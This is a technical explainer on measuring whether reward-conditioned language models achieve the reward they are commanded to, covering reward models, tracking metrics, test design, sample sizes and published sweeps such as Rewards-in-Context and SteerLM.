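# Measuring whether reward-conditioned language models achieve the reward they are commanded to

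## What is a reward-conditioned language model asked to do?

A reward-conditioned language model takes a prompt and a target score, and should write an answer that earns that score. A separate program, the reward model, takes the prompt and the answer and returns a score that should reflect how good the answer is. A user might ask for a score of 2 and expect an excellent answer, or ask for 0 and expect a middling one. The requested score is the commanded reward, or command, and the score the finished answer receives is the achieved reward. The usual training procedure never compares the two, so measurement is needed to find out whether the achieved reward follows the command.

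### Reward models and the usual way of using them

A reward model is itself a neural network, and it learns from human judgments. People can rate answers one at a time, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes pairwise comparison as one of the simplest and most common forms of feedback: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers lean on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the basis of the standard reward model. It ties the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ to the gap between their scores:

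$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. A gap of 0 means a coin toss. A gap of 1 means that the judge picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

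$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the network scores the preferred answer two points above the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it has them the wrong way round by two points, the pair adds about 2.13.

This formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and nothing in the loss forces a 1.5 on a cooking question to mean the same as a 1.5 on a tax question. The scales may line up reasonably well in practice because a single network scores both, but the comparisons don't guarantee it. This matters when someone wants to command a reward of 1.5, although it hardly affects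 the ranking of two answers to the same prompt.

Most developers never command anything of the kind. They use the reward model to push scores upward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

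where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from that starting point. There is no target level anywhere in this expression. More reward is always better, until the drift penalty outweighs it.

### The conditional recipe

Conditional training uses the same reward model to score a set of existing answers, including bad ones, and uses the scores as labels. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) used about 100,000 answers in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. Because raw scores have no fixed range, developers usually subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so that 0 means an average answer in the dataset and 1 means an answer one standard deviation better.

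Each score then goes into the input beside the prompt, as ordinary text. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, who do this with several reward models at once, keep one decimal place. An invented training example would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How do I get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper? |
| Score, after a short text marker | 0.8 |
| Answer to predict | Blot it with cold water, dab on diluted white vinegar, and let it dry flat. |

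The same prompt might also appear with the label −1.4 and the answer "Boil it." Both examples are useful because each shows what an answer with its score looks like.

Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, the one that teaches any language model to predict the next word or word fragment:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x, R, y_{<i}\big), \qquad R = r(x,y)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $y_{<i}$ denotes the answer tokens before it, and $R$ is the normalized, rounded score. Without $R$, this would be plain supervised fine-tuning. During training, the score describes an existing answer. At the time of use no answer exists yet, so the user chooses a score, which serves as a command to produce an answer that earns it.

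Why should that work at all? Suppose the model fitted its data perfectly. It would then have learned the distribution of answers in the data, cut down to those with the stated score:

$$p(y \mid x, R) \;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[\,r(x,y) = R\,]$$

The last factor is 1 for answers that score $R$ and 0 for all others, so every answer written under command $R$ would score $R$, up to rounding. In this ideal case, the recipe would produce perfect tracking, at least for scores that occur in the data. Real models fall short, and the training loss indicates little about how far, because it measures how well the model predicts existing answers, without scoring new ones.

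Some versions do generate new answers during training. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024), the model writes answers under a command for the best level, a scorer labels each answer with the level it reached, and training continues on the answers with those labels. An answer that missed its command becomes a correct example of another level, and no term in the loss penalizes the miss.

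### What counts as a hit

Commands come in several forms, and they don't all make the same demand.

| Form of command | Example | What a hit means |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal score | 0.8 | A point: the answer scores 0.8, to rounding |
| Quantile token | "second-best fifth" | An interval between two cut-offs |
| Attribute level | helpfulness 7, on a scale of 0 to 9 | A step on a coarse scale |
| High/low token | "good" | Any score above a threshold |
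| Verbal feedback | "Mediocre" | An interval if the words stand for score bands; otherwise a matching label, or only the right order |

The meaning of a quantile token, used in a 2022 method called Quark, depends on which answers were ranked together. Abadal Lloret and colleagues rebuilt Quark for a summarization task and found it crucial to rank the 96 sampled summaries of each post against one another, rather than pool summaries of all posts. A command for the top fifth then means the top fifth for that post, so summaries of different posts can both satisfy it with quite different raw scores. This is sensible because the reward's zero is arbitrary, but it means the command cannot specify an absolute level of reward.

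When the command specifies attribute levels, as in the 2023 method SteerLM, the test for success depends on the scorer. Whole-number scores can match the commanded level exactly, but decimal scores require a rule for whether 6.6, for example, counts as a 7.

Reward conditioning is least demanding when the model is given only a high or low token. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put one of two tokens before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score reached a threshold. An answer that barely reaches the threshold satisfies the "good" token as fully as one that scores far above it.

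Some verbal commands stand for numerical rewards, and others don't. The five words that Abadal Lloret and colleagues used for summaries, from "Excellent" to "Horrible", each represented a quantile band of reward. For dialogue, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, choose among labels such as "Harmless and helpful" without a numerical score. With these labels, one can check whether the same judge would give an answer the label that was commanded, or whether answers to "very helpful" commands beat answers to "helpful" ones, but not by how many points an answer missed. They also tried free-form written feedback, but the model failed to align with it.

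Even a command given as a decimal specifies only the score. A curt, correct answer and a long, friendly one with a mistake could both score 0.4, and either would achieve a commanded reward of 0.4.

### Levels, weights and reward functions

Two other kinds of input look very much like a commanded reward.

One is a set of weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a model on prompts that open with phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". This sounds like a request for a level of harmlessness, but it isn't one. During training the reward is a weighted sum,

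$$r = 0.8\, r_{\text{harmless}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{helpful}}$$

and reinforcement learning pushes that sum as high as it will go. The 80% is an exchange rate between two goods. No single answer is 80% harmless in this sense, and a model that improved on both counts would serve the instruction better, whereas a model under a command of 0.8 would overshoot. What one can test is whether shifting the weights shifts the balance of the answers.

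In *Rewards-in-Context*, users state weights, and a formula converts them into target levels before anything reaches the model. With two objectives weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the rule that Yang and colleagues prefer sets the first target at the highest score in that objective's training data and the second target 40% of the way up that objective's range. The model sees only the target levels, so it is fair to test whether the rewards it achieves track them.

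The other similar method is also called reward-conditioned. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026), a simulated robot's controller receives a description of the reward function, such as how heavily to count speed against effort, and tries to collect as much of that reward as possible. It has no target amount, so there is no commanded score to compare with the outcome.

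### Where the idea came from

Commanded rewards began in reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as a program playing a video game, normally learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) instead proposed giving the agent a desired reward and a time limit as inputs, and training it to reproduce the actions that earned that much reward in the past. He also described "more than" commands, which the agent learns from past runs labelled with half or three quarters of the reward they earned. Korbak's "good" token is a similar kind of command.

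Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down what such an agent has to learn. It is the probability of an action $a$ in state $s$, given that the next $d^h$ steps bring a total reward of exactly $d^r$:

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = P\big(A = a \mid R_{d^h} = d^r,\; S = s\big)$$

In their toy example, one action from the starting state earns 2 points but leads to a state where the next move loses 1 point. Another action earns 1 point immediately. An agent commanded to earn 2 points in one step should take the first action, and an agent commanded to earn 1 point in one step should take the second. An agent commanded to earn 1 point in two steps should take the first action, because gaining 2 points and then losing 1 leaves a total of 1.

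In the same month, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) argued in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that a mediocre run is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre reward. The language-model recipe still rests on this argument. They also multiplied the target into every intermediate layer of their network, which keeps the network from ignoring it. So the worry that a command might have no effect dates from the start of the method.

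Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) brought reward conditioning closer to language models in *Decision Transformer*, which trained the GPT architecture, built for text, on sequences of desired rewards, states and actions. They varied the target reward over a wide range and found that target and achieved reward were highly correlated on every task, with an almost perfect match on some, including the video game Pong. A later paper, *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, reports that the target hardly influences the Decision Transformer's actions, because the network attends too little to the tokens that carry it. The two findings are partly compatible, since achieved reward can correlate highly with the target while varying far less than the target does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still presents reward conditioning as a widely used strategy.

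After every step, the Decision Transformer subtracts the reward just earned from the target, so its input always includes the reward still to be earned. A language model under the recipe above instead gets a single score for the whole answer, after the last word, so the command stays the same throughout and the model gets no signal that it is overshooting.

### Who needs the middle of the range

Most people who use these methods want the best available answer, so they command a high reward. The tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the user set the reward to its maximum. Hu and colleagues evaluated their model at only one commanded reward, a high one. Korbak and colleagues sampled only under "good", and judged that way, the method did very well. The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model with standard pretraining.

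For this purpose, only the command for the highest reward has to work. A command of 0 need not produce a reward of 0, and some training procedures are deliberately designed without regard for accuracy at low rewards. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best runs in their agent's training data, and warned that the agent might not reliably obey commands for low rewards. A strong benchmark result from a reward-conditioned model is therefore poor evidence that the reward it achieves matches the one commanded across the whole range.

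Other uses require the model to achieve intermediate rewards. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* mentions video games and education tools, where an opponent that always plays at full strength is unsuitable for a beginner. For text, the natural cases are attributes such as humour, since a reader may want some humour but not the maximum.

The most demanding use comes from AI safety. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) starts from the observation that an agent that maximizes a flawed measure of success often takes extreme or nonsensical actions. It proposes instead an agent with limited goals, which receives an "aspiration set", a region of acceptable outcomes, and must bring its expected totals inside that region. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at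 most one euro each, with no credit for an eleventh piece. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) works through the simplest version, in which the aspiration is a single number that the expected total must equal.

That is very close to a commanded reward. In *Informal introduction*, the opening essay of the same project, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) call the Decision Transformer the closest existing design they know of. But the goal concerns the expected total, so an agent that scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half fulfils an aspiration of 1, even though it never scores 1. The project's working hypotheses also rule out a lone neural network as the decision-maker and require a hard-coded decision procedure with properties that people can verify in advance. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues is proven to meet any feasible aspiration if its model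 of the environment is right. A reward-conditioned language model has no such proof, so only measurement can show whether it stops at the commanded level.

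## How is a command compared with the score it produces?

A tester gives the model many commands, scores the answers and compares each achieved reward with its command. The result depends heavily on details such as which prompts get which commands and what the tester averages before computing a correlation. In the example below, the same model has a correlation of 1 or 0.58 depending on the averaging. The model delivers only 40% of the change in reward that the user asks for, and a reader could not tell this from either correlation.

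### Running the test

The test begins with commands spaced evenly over the training range, the interval of scores that appeared as labels in the conditioning data. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* used seven targets for its game-playing and robot-control agents, evenly spaced from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of total rewards in the training data. Even spacing matters because normalized scores usually cluster around 0. If the commands clustered there too, most of them would ask for a nearly average answer, and a model that ignored them would often score close to the target anyway. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) sampled its goals uniformly for a similar reason. People often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely for one that is more formal and shorter, so a test built from real requests would include few of the second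 kind.

The next step is to choose prompts that the model did not see in training. The model should answer each prompt several times at every command. Studies of controlling tone and style give an idea of how many prompts and commands to use. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used ten levels and 300 questions for each attribute, such as anger or conciseness. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) used five levels and 75 inputs for each of three writing tasks. Chang and colleagues used 64 source texts and set 32 goals for each.

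The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, should stay at its normal setting. Lowering it usually makes answers to the same command more alike, so the test would understate how much they vary in use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it even when only the average matters. In one of his examples, a true/false test, setting the temperature to zero turns mild preferences into certainties and triples the remaining variance, from 1/12 to 1/4.

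The tester also has to name the scorer and normalize the achieved scores with the same mean and standard deviation used for the training labels. Normalizing them with their own mean and standard deviation instead can make a flat curve look steep. A later section discusses whether the reward model that produced the labels is a suitable scorer. The tester should also check that the answers still address the prompt, since a model can easily meet a command for a low score by producing gibberish. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo to rate relevance.

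Finally, the test needs a baseline in which the model answers the same prompts with no score in the input, and the scores of those answers are compared with every command on the grid. This shows how close the scores come to the commands when the model isn't given them. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026), which controls a chatbot's personality traits on a scale of 0 to 100, gives a simpler reference. Always returning the midpoint, 50, produces a root-mean-square error of 28.9 against uniformly random targets, and several of the methods compared in the paper did no better.

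### A worked example

Take an invented model and five commands. At each command $c$, the achieved rewards $A$ have the average $m(c) = 0.1 + 0.4c$.

| Command | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average achieved reward | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average minus command | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

The middle row is the tracking curve. The scores of single answers spread around it with a standard deviation of 0.8 at every command, and this spread is called the scatter. Half of its variance of 0.64 comes from the prompts, because answers to some prompts score higher than answers to others under every command. The other half is chance variation among answers to the same prompt. Calculations below that need the shape of the distribution use a normal curve.

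Pearson's correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c, A)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(c)\operatorname{Var}(A)}}$$

The commands have a variance of 2. The averages have a variance of $0.4^2 \times 2 = 0.32$, so single answers have a total variance of $0.32 + 0.64 = 0.96$. The covariance between commands and single answers is 0.8, which gives a correlation of $r = 0.8/\sqrt{2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.58$. The five averages lie exactly on a line, so their correlation with the commands is 1. Any rising line would give the same correlation, however shallow or far from its target. Correlation also depends on how widely the commands are spread. If they had a variance of 1, the correlation for single answers from the same model would be only 0.45.

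Spearman's rank correlation replaces the scores by their ranks before computing $r$. It works for curved relationships and for judges that can order answers but can't put a number on them. With $n$ untied items and a difference $d$ between each item's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On a five-step grid, swapping two neighbours lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.9, whether they differed slightly or by two points. Because $\rho$ does not depend on the size of the steps, the example's averages again score a perfect 1.

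Order violations are easier to picture. One occurs when the lower of two commands produces the higher-scoring answer to the same prompt. In the example, this happens 31% of the time for neighbouring commands and 2% for the two ends of the grid. The rate over all ten pairs of commands is 19%, compared with 50% for a model that ignores its command. This rate is useful to someone who will compare two actual answers, but it doesn't measure distance from the target either.

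The slope and intercept come from fitting a line to the answers:

$$b = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c, A)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)}, \qquad a = \bar{A} - b\,\bar{c}$$

Here $b = 0.4$ and $a = 0.1$. Perfect tracking needs a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 is compression, which means that scores are too low for high commands and too high for low ones. Scatter doesn't change the slope, so a good slope doesn't guarantee that any single answer scores close to its command. A straight-line fit can also hide a curve in the averages. If commands of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 produce average scores of −1.75, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 1.75, the slope is exactly 1, yet raising the command from 1 to 2 raises the average score by only 0.25.

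Error measures compare each answer with its own command:

$$\text{MAE} = \mathbb{E}\,|A - c|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,(A - c)^2$$

The example has a mean absolute error of 0.95 and a mean squared error of 1.37. The absolute error is easier to read because it is in points of reward. The squared error gives more weight to large misses, and its square root, 1.17, is also in points. Neither error shows whether the answers scored too high or too low, or whether they missed because their average was off or because their scores varied widely.

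The hit rate is the share of answers within a tolerance of the command. Any answer outside the tolerance counts as zero, however far off it is. With a tolerance of half a point, the example hits 31% of the time. Widening the tolerance to one point raises that to 58% without any change in the model, so the tester should fix the tolerance before looking at the results. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) required an exact match on five attributes at once, and left out prompts whose ordinary answer already matched. Leaving out those prompts sensibly avoids crediting the method for answers that were already right, but it also hides any damage the method does to them. In one of the paper's tests, the method reached a success rate of 8%, while the total distance to the target fell only from 2.19 to 2.16.

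The table sets the example beside an uncommanded baseline with the same overall average and the same scatter.

| Measure, on single answers | Example | Uncommanded baseline | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| Order violations, same prompt | 19% | 50% | 0% |
| Slope | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.95 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1.37 | 2.65 | 0 |
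| Hit rate within 0.5 | 31% | 20% | 100% |

The example model clearly responds to its command, and it is still a poor instrument for anyone who wants a particular score.

A high correlation can accompany a large error in real results too. In tests by Cho and colleagues, one existing method had a correlation of 0.78 between target and measured trait, but its root-mean-square error was 26.8, barely better than always answering 50. Another method had a correlation of 0.93 and an error of 20.7. The correlations and errors are only roughly comparable, because the correlations came from varying one trait at a time and the errors from 25 random personality profiles.

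Some researchers want a single number that takes in both. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares ratings by models and by people, reports Lin's concordance coefficient beside the rank correlation and the root-mean-square error. In the notation used here it is

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(c,A)}{\operatorname{Var}(c) + \operatorname{Var}(A) + (\bar{A} - \bar{c})^2}$$

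and it reaches 1 only if every point lies on the line where achieved and commanded reward are equal. The five averages, which had a perfect Pearson correlation, get 0.69, and single answers get 0.54. That is a fairer grade, though a reader still can't tell from it what went wrong.

### Splitting the error in two

Squared error has one advantage over the absolute kind: it splits exactly into a part due to the average and a part due to scatter. Fix a command $c$, and write the miss of a single answer as

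$$A - c = \big(A - m(c)\big) + \big(m(c) - c\big)$$

The first bracket is the answer's distance from the average, and the second is the average's distance from the command. Squaring produces two squares and a cross term, $2\,(A - m(c))(m(c) - c)$. At a fixed command the second factor is a constant, and the first averages to zero by the definition of $m(c)$, so the cross term vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A-c)^2 \mid c\big] = \underbrace{\big(m(c)-c\big)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{s(c)^2}_{\text{scatter squared}}$$

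In the example, the squared gaps are 1.69, 0.49, 0.01, 0.25 and 1.21, which average 0.73. Adding the scatter term, $0.8^2 = 0.64$, gives the total of 1.37. When the tracking curve is straight and the grid is centred at 0, miscalibration splits further into $a^2 + (1-b)^2\operatorname{Var}(c) = 0.01 + 0.72$. The 0.01 comes from the curve sitting slightly too high, and the 0.72 comes from its low slope.

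The two parts need different fixes. A user who knows the curve can correct for miscalibration by commanding 1 to get an average of 0.5. This works only for averages that the model can reach. Extending the line to an average of 2 would mean commanding 4.75, which is far outside the grid, where nobody has checked that the line continues. Adjusting the command in this way does not correct for the scatter. A model with perfect averages and a scatter of 1.2 would have a squared error of 1.44, which is larger than the example's, even though it would follow its commands far better on average.

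Zhou and colleagues report a similar pair of numbers for each level, the absolute error of the average and the standard deviation. In the example, these would be 0.74 and 0.8. Adding them doesn't give the error of single answers, but they measure the two faults separately.

With only a few answers per command, the estimated miscalibration is too large on average, because the answers' average score differs from the command partly by chance. The expected excess is the squared standard error of that average, and subtracting it corrects the estimate. Five independent answers per command would add about 0.13 to the true miscalibration of 0.73.

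### Averaging before correlating

Many plots of tracking show one averaged point per command, often with a correlation computed from those points. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the scatter variance by $n$ and leaves the slope alone, so the correlation becomes roughly

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{b^2\operatorname{Var}(c)}{b^2\operatorname{Var}(c) + s^2/n}}$$

In the example, this rises from 0.58 with one answer to 0.82 with four, 0.94 with sixteen and 0.99 with a hundred, although the model hasn't changed. It rises even faster if the same prompts appear at every command, because differences between prompts then shift all the averages together.

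Correlating averages can make even a nearly useless command look effective. Suppose the slope were 0.04, so that going from the lowest command to the highest raised the average score by 0.16. Single answers would correlate with the command at 0.07, but averages of a thousand answers per command would correlate at about 0.91. The higher figure is good evidence that the command has some effect, but it doesn't show that a user would notice it. A correlation of averages should therefore always be labeled as one and reported alongside the correlation of single answers.

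### Prompts that always score high

Some prompts get high scores whatever the command. They may be easy, or the reward model's zero point may be lower for them, which its training permits. If each prompt is run with only one command, these differences between prompts get mixed up with the effect of the command.

Two prompts could share the example's slope of 0.4, with the question about coffee stains always scoring one point above the average and a question about tax always scoring one point below it.

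| Prompt | Average at command −1 | Average at command 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee stain | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Tax | −1.3 | −0.5 |

Running the stain question only at a command of −1 and the tax question only at a command of 1 gives achieved rewards of 0.7 and −0.5, an apparent slope of −0.6. Swapping the commands gives −1.3 for the tax question at −1 and 1.5 for the stain question at 1, an apparent slope of 1.4. Running both questions at both commands gives the correct slope of 0.4.

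A test design that looks natural can produce assignments this unlucky. A tester might take held-out answers with their scores, give the model each prompt with its answer's score as the command, and check whether the model reproduces that score. Prompts whose answers tend to score high then receive high commands. Suppose half of the variance in those scores comes from the prompt, and a model ignores its command but writes answers whose scores vary in the same way. Commanded and achieved reward will correlate at 0.5, with a slope of 0.5. This model would do better on slope than the one in the worked example, which does respond to its commands.

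Assigning commands to prompts at random removes the bias but leaves the differences between prompts in the data as noise. Running every prompt at every command allows the tester to remove them, by subtracting each prompt's own average before correlating. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe this method for experiments that measure the same people several times. They fit parallel lines, one per person, with a shared slope and separate intercepts. With prompts in place of people, the result is

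$$r_{\text{within}} = \pm\sqrt{\frac{SS_{\text{command}}}{SS_{\text{command}} + SS_{\text{error}}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{command}}$ is the variation that the shared slope accounts for, $SS_{\text{error}}$ is what remains around the parallel lines, and the sign is that of the slope. In the example the two are equal, so the within-prompt correlation is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, against 0.58 for the pooled answers. To show how far apart the levels of analysis can lie, Bakdash and Marusich construct data with a correlation of 0.96 within people and only 0.13 after averaging each person's measurements into one point.

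The shared slope is an assumption. If a higher command raises the score on cooking questions but lowers it on tax questions, the parallel lines fit badly and $r_{\text{within}}$ drops towards zero, just as it would if the command had no effect on any prompt. Plotting a separate line for each prompt distinguishes the two cases. Labroo and colleagues avoid the assumption by computing a rank correlation for each prompt and averaging the results.

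Pooling doesn't always mislead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open language models can explain closed ones, checked its pooled results by centring within prompts, and no median $r^2$ changed by more than 0.05. The check takes almost no extra work once the data exist. Centring keeps prompt offsets from affecting the correlation and the slope, but the mean squared error still includes them, because a command for 1.5 sets a target of 1.5 on every prompt.

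### How many answers are enough

An average over $N$ prompts with $K$ answers each has a standard error, the typical distance from the value that endless testing would give, of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{answer}}/K}{N}}$$

This is Miller's formula, with $V_{\text{prompt}}$ for the variance between prompts and $V_{\text{answer}}$ for the variance among answers to one prompt, each 0.32 in the example. A hundred prompts with one answer each give a standard error of 0.080. With four answers each, it falls to 0.063. Treating those 400 answers as independent would give 0.040, which is too small, because four answers to an easy prompt all score high for the same reason. The library *evalci* (2026) includes a correction for this mistake. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one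 calculated by treating the questions as independent.

Telling two commands apart takes fewer answers if both use the same prompts. Miller wrote his sample-size formula for comparing two models, but it serves equally well for one model under two commands:

$$N = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2 + V_1/K_1 + V_2/K_2\big)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the answer variances under the two commands, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true effect of the step varies between prompts. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the first factor is about 7.85. In the example, neighbouring commands differ by 0.4 and the step has the same effect on every prompt, so $\omega^2 = 0$. The formula gives 32 prompts, each answered once per command, for a total of 64 answers. If each command had different prompts, the variance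 between prompts would add to the error, and the total would be 126 answers.

The number of prompts needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. The same test would need 503 prompts if the slope were 0.1. Checking all four neighbouring pairs also creates four chances of a false alarm, and a strict correction for this raises the number of prompts in the example from 32 to 45.

Sampling more answers per prompt is often worthwhile. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, when both models answered the same questions, chance variation in their answers usually exceeded variation between questions. On a benchmark of 164 coding problems, pairing the models by question and averaging over several answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. More answers can't replace a varied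 set of prompts, though, because they don't reduce $\omega^2$.

Slopes, correlations and the two parts of the error have less convenient formulas. A tester can instead redraw the set of prompts at random many times, with repeats, and recompute the measure each time. Each draw must keep all of a prompt's answers together, just as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than separate paraphrases. That paper also runs a null test, which carries over well. Here, the tester would compare two batches of answers written under the same command and confirm that the analysis shows no difference.

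All of these intervals describe one fixed setup. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variation from the wording of instructions, the choice of judge and the temperature does not shrink as the number of test items grows. For a reward-conditioned model, the wording includes the marker before the score and the number of decimal places. Testing more prompts with "0.8" won't show whether "0.80" produces the same answers, so the tester has to try both.

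### The minimum to report

A paper that presents a model as following commanded rewards should give at least:

- the scorer and its version, the mean and standard deviation used for normalization, and the training range;
- the commands, the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt and command, the temperature, and whether every prompt ran at every command;
- the average achieved reward and the scatter at each command;
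- the slope and intercept, with the within-prompt correlation of single answers;
- the mean squared error, split into miscalibration and scatter, beside the same figure for the uncommanded baseline;
- confidence intervals that treat the prompt, and not the single answer, as the unit.

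## Does a higher command produce a higher score?

A higher command usually produces a higher score on average, at least for models trained on scored answers. However, most published tests give only a rising plot or a few averages, without a slope or a within-prompt correlation, and they rarely measure whether the answer is correct. The more careful sweeps come from related research that puts the requested level in an instruction to an ordinary chat model. In those sweeps, the effect depends heavily on the attribute, with formality following the command almost perfectly and clarity and correctness sometimes barely changing.

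### Numerical rewards

The closest thing to a direct test is a plot in *Rewards-in-Context*. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on answers labelled with normalized scores to one decimal place. For this plot, they trained with one reward at a time and compared the commanded reward with the reward the model's answers to test prompts received.

They call commanded and achieved rewards positively correlated but give no coefficient. A positive correlation could also describe a very shallow curve, or one that rises in the middle and is flat at both ends. Problems are most likely at the ends because the model has the fewest examples there. In the dialogue data, which contains about 160,000 prompts with answers, rewards cluster at the centre and few answers score high on two rewards at once.

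The method then relies on more than a positive correlation. To convert a user's weights into target scores, Yang and colleagues need a function $\phi$ from the desired reward $R$ to the obtained reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They treat it as roughly a straight line:

$$\phi(R) = \frac{R - r^{\min}}{r^{\max} - r^{\min}}$$

Here $r^{\min}$ and $r^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the training data. The formula assumes that the obtained reward rises linearly with the commanded reward across the whole range, but the slope doesn't have to be 1. If obtained rewards covered only 40% of the training range, rescaling them would give the same $\phi$. That is good enough for trading one objective against another, but not for a user who commands a reward of 1.5 and wants the output to achieve it.

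The main results contain another sweep, although the paper presents it as a comparison of methods. With two objectives, the conversion rule keeps one target at its maximum and varies the other across its range in steps of a fifth. Yang and colleagues report that the average rewards shift with the weights, both for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts. Each point is the average score of answers to 2,000 prompts, so a clear trend is weak evidence about single answers. The scores come from the same reward models that labeled the training data.

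### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia published numbers in *SteerLM*. They trained a 43-billion-parameter model on answers labelled from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity. The labels came from an attribute prediction model, which serves as a reward model.

The toxicity test used the opening turns of 100 conversations from a dataset of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, all from the most inappropriate category. Answers were generated at four commanded levels and scored with the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that was not used to label the training data.

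| Commanded toxicity | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Perspective score | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.104 |

The average score rises with each step up in the command, and a second judge confirmed this order, but the effect is small. Going from the lowest command to the highest raises the average by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more than half of that increase comes from the first step. ChatGPT-3.5, with no command at all, scored 0.066. The command and score scales don't measure quite the same thing, so 0.04 isn't strictly a slope. Still, level 9 might not be toxic enough for someone writing a video game villain's dialogue, one of the uses Dong and colleagues suggest. The averages also don't show how often a single prompt got a less toxic answer under a higher command.

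The humour test covers two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model said it knew none at level 6 or below but told one at level 9, which is closer to an abrupt change than a gradual increase in humour. When asked how to spend a day, it gave a plain list at low levels, added a cheeky remark at level 6 and flirted with the user at level 9.

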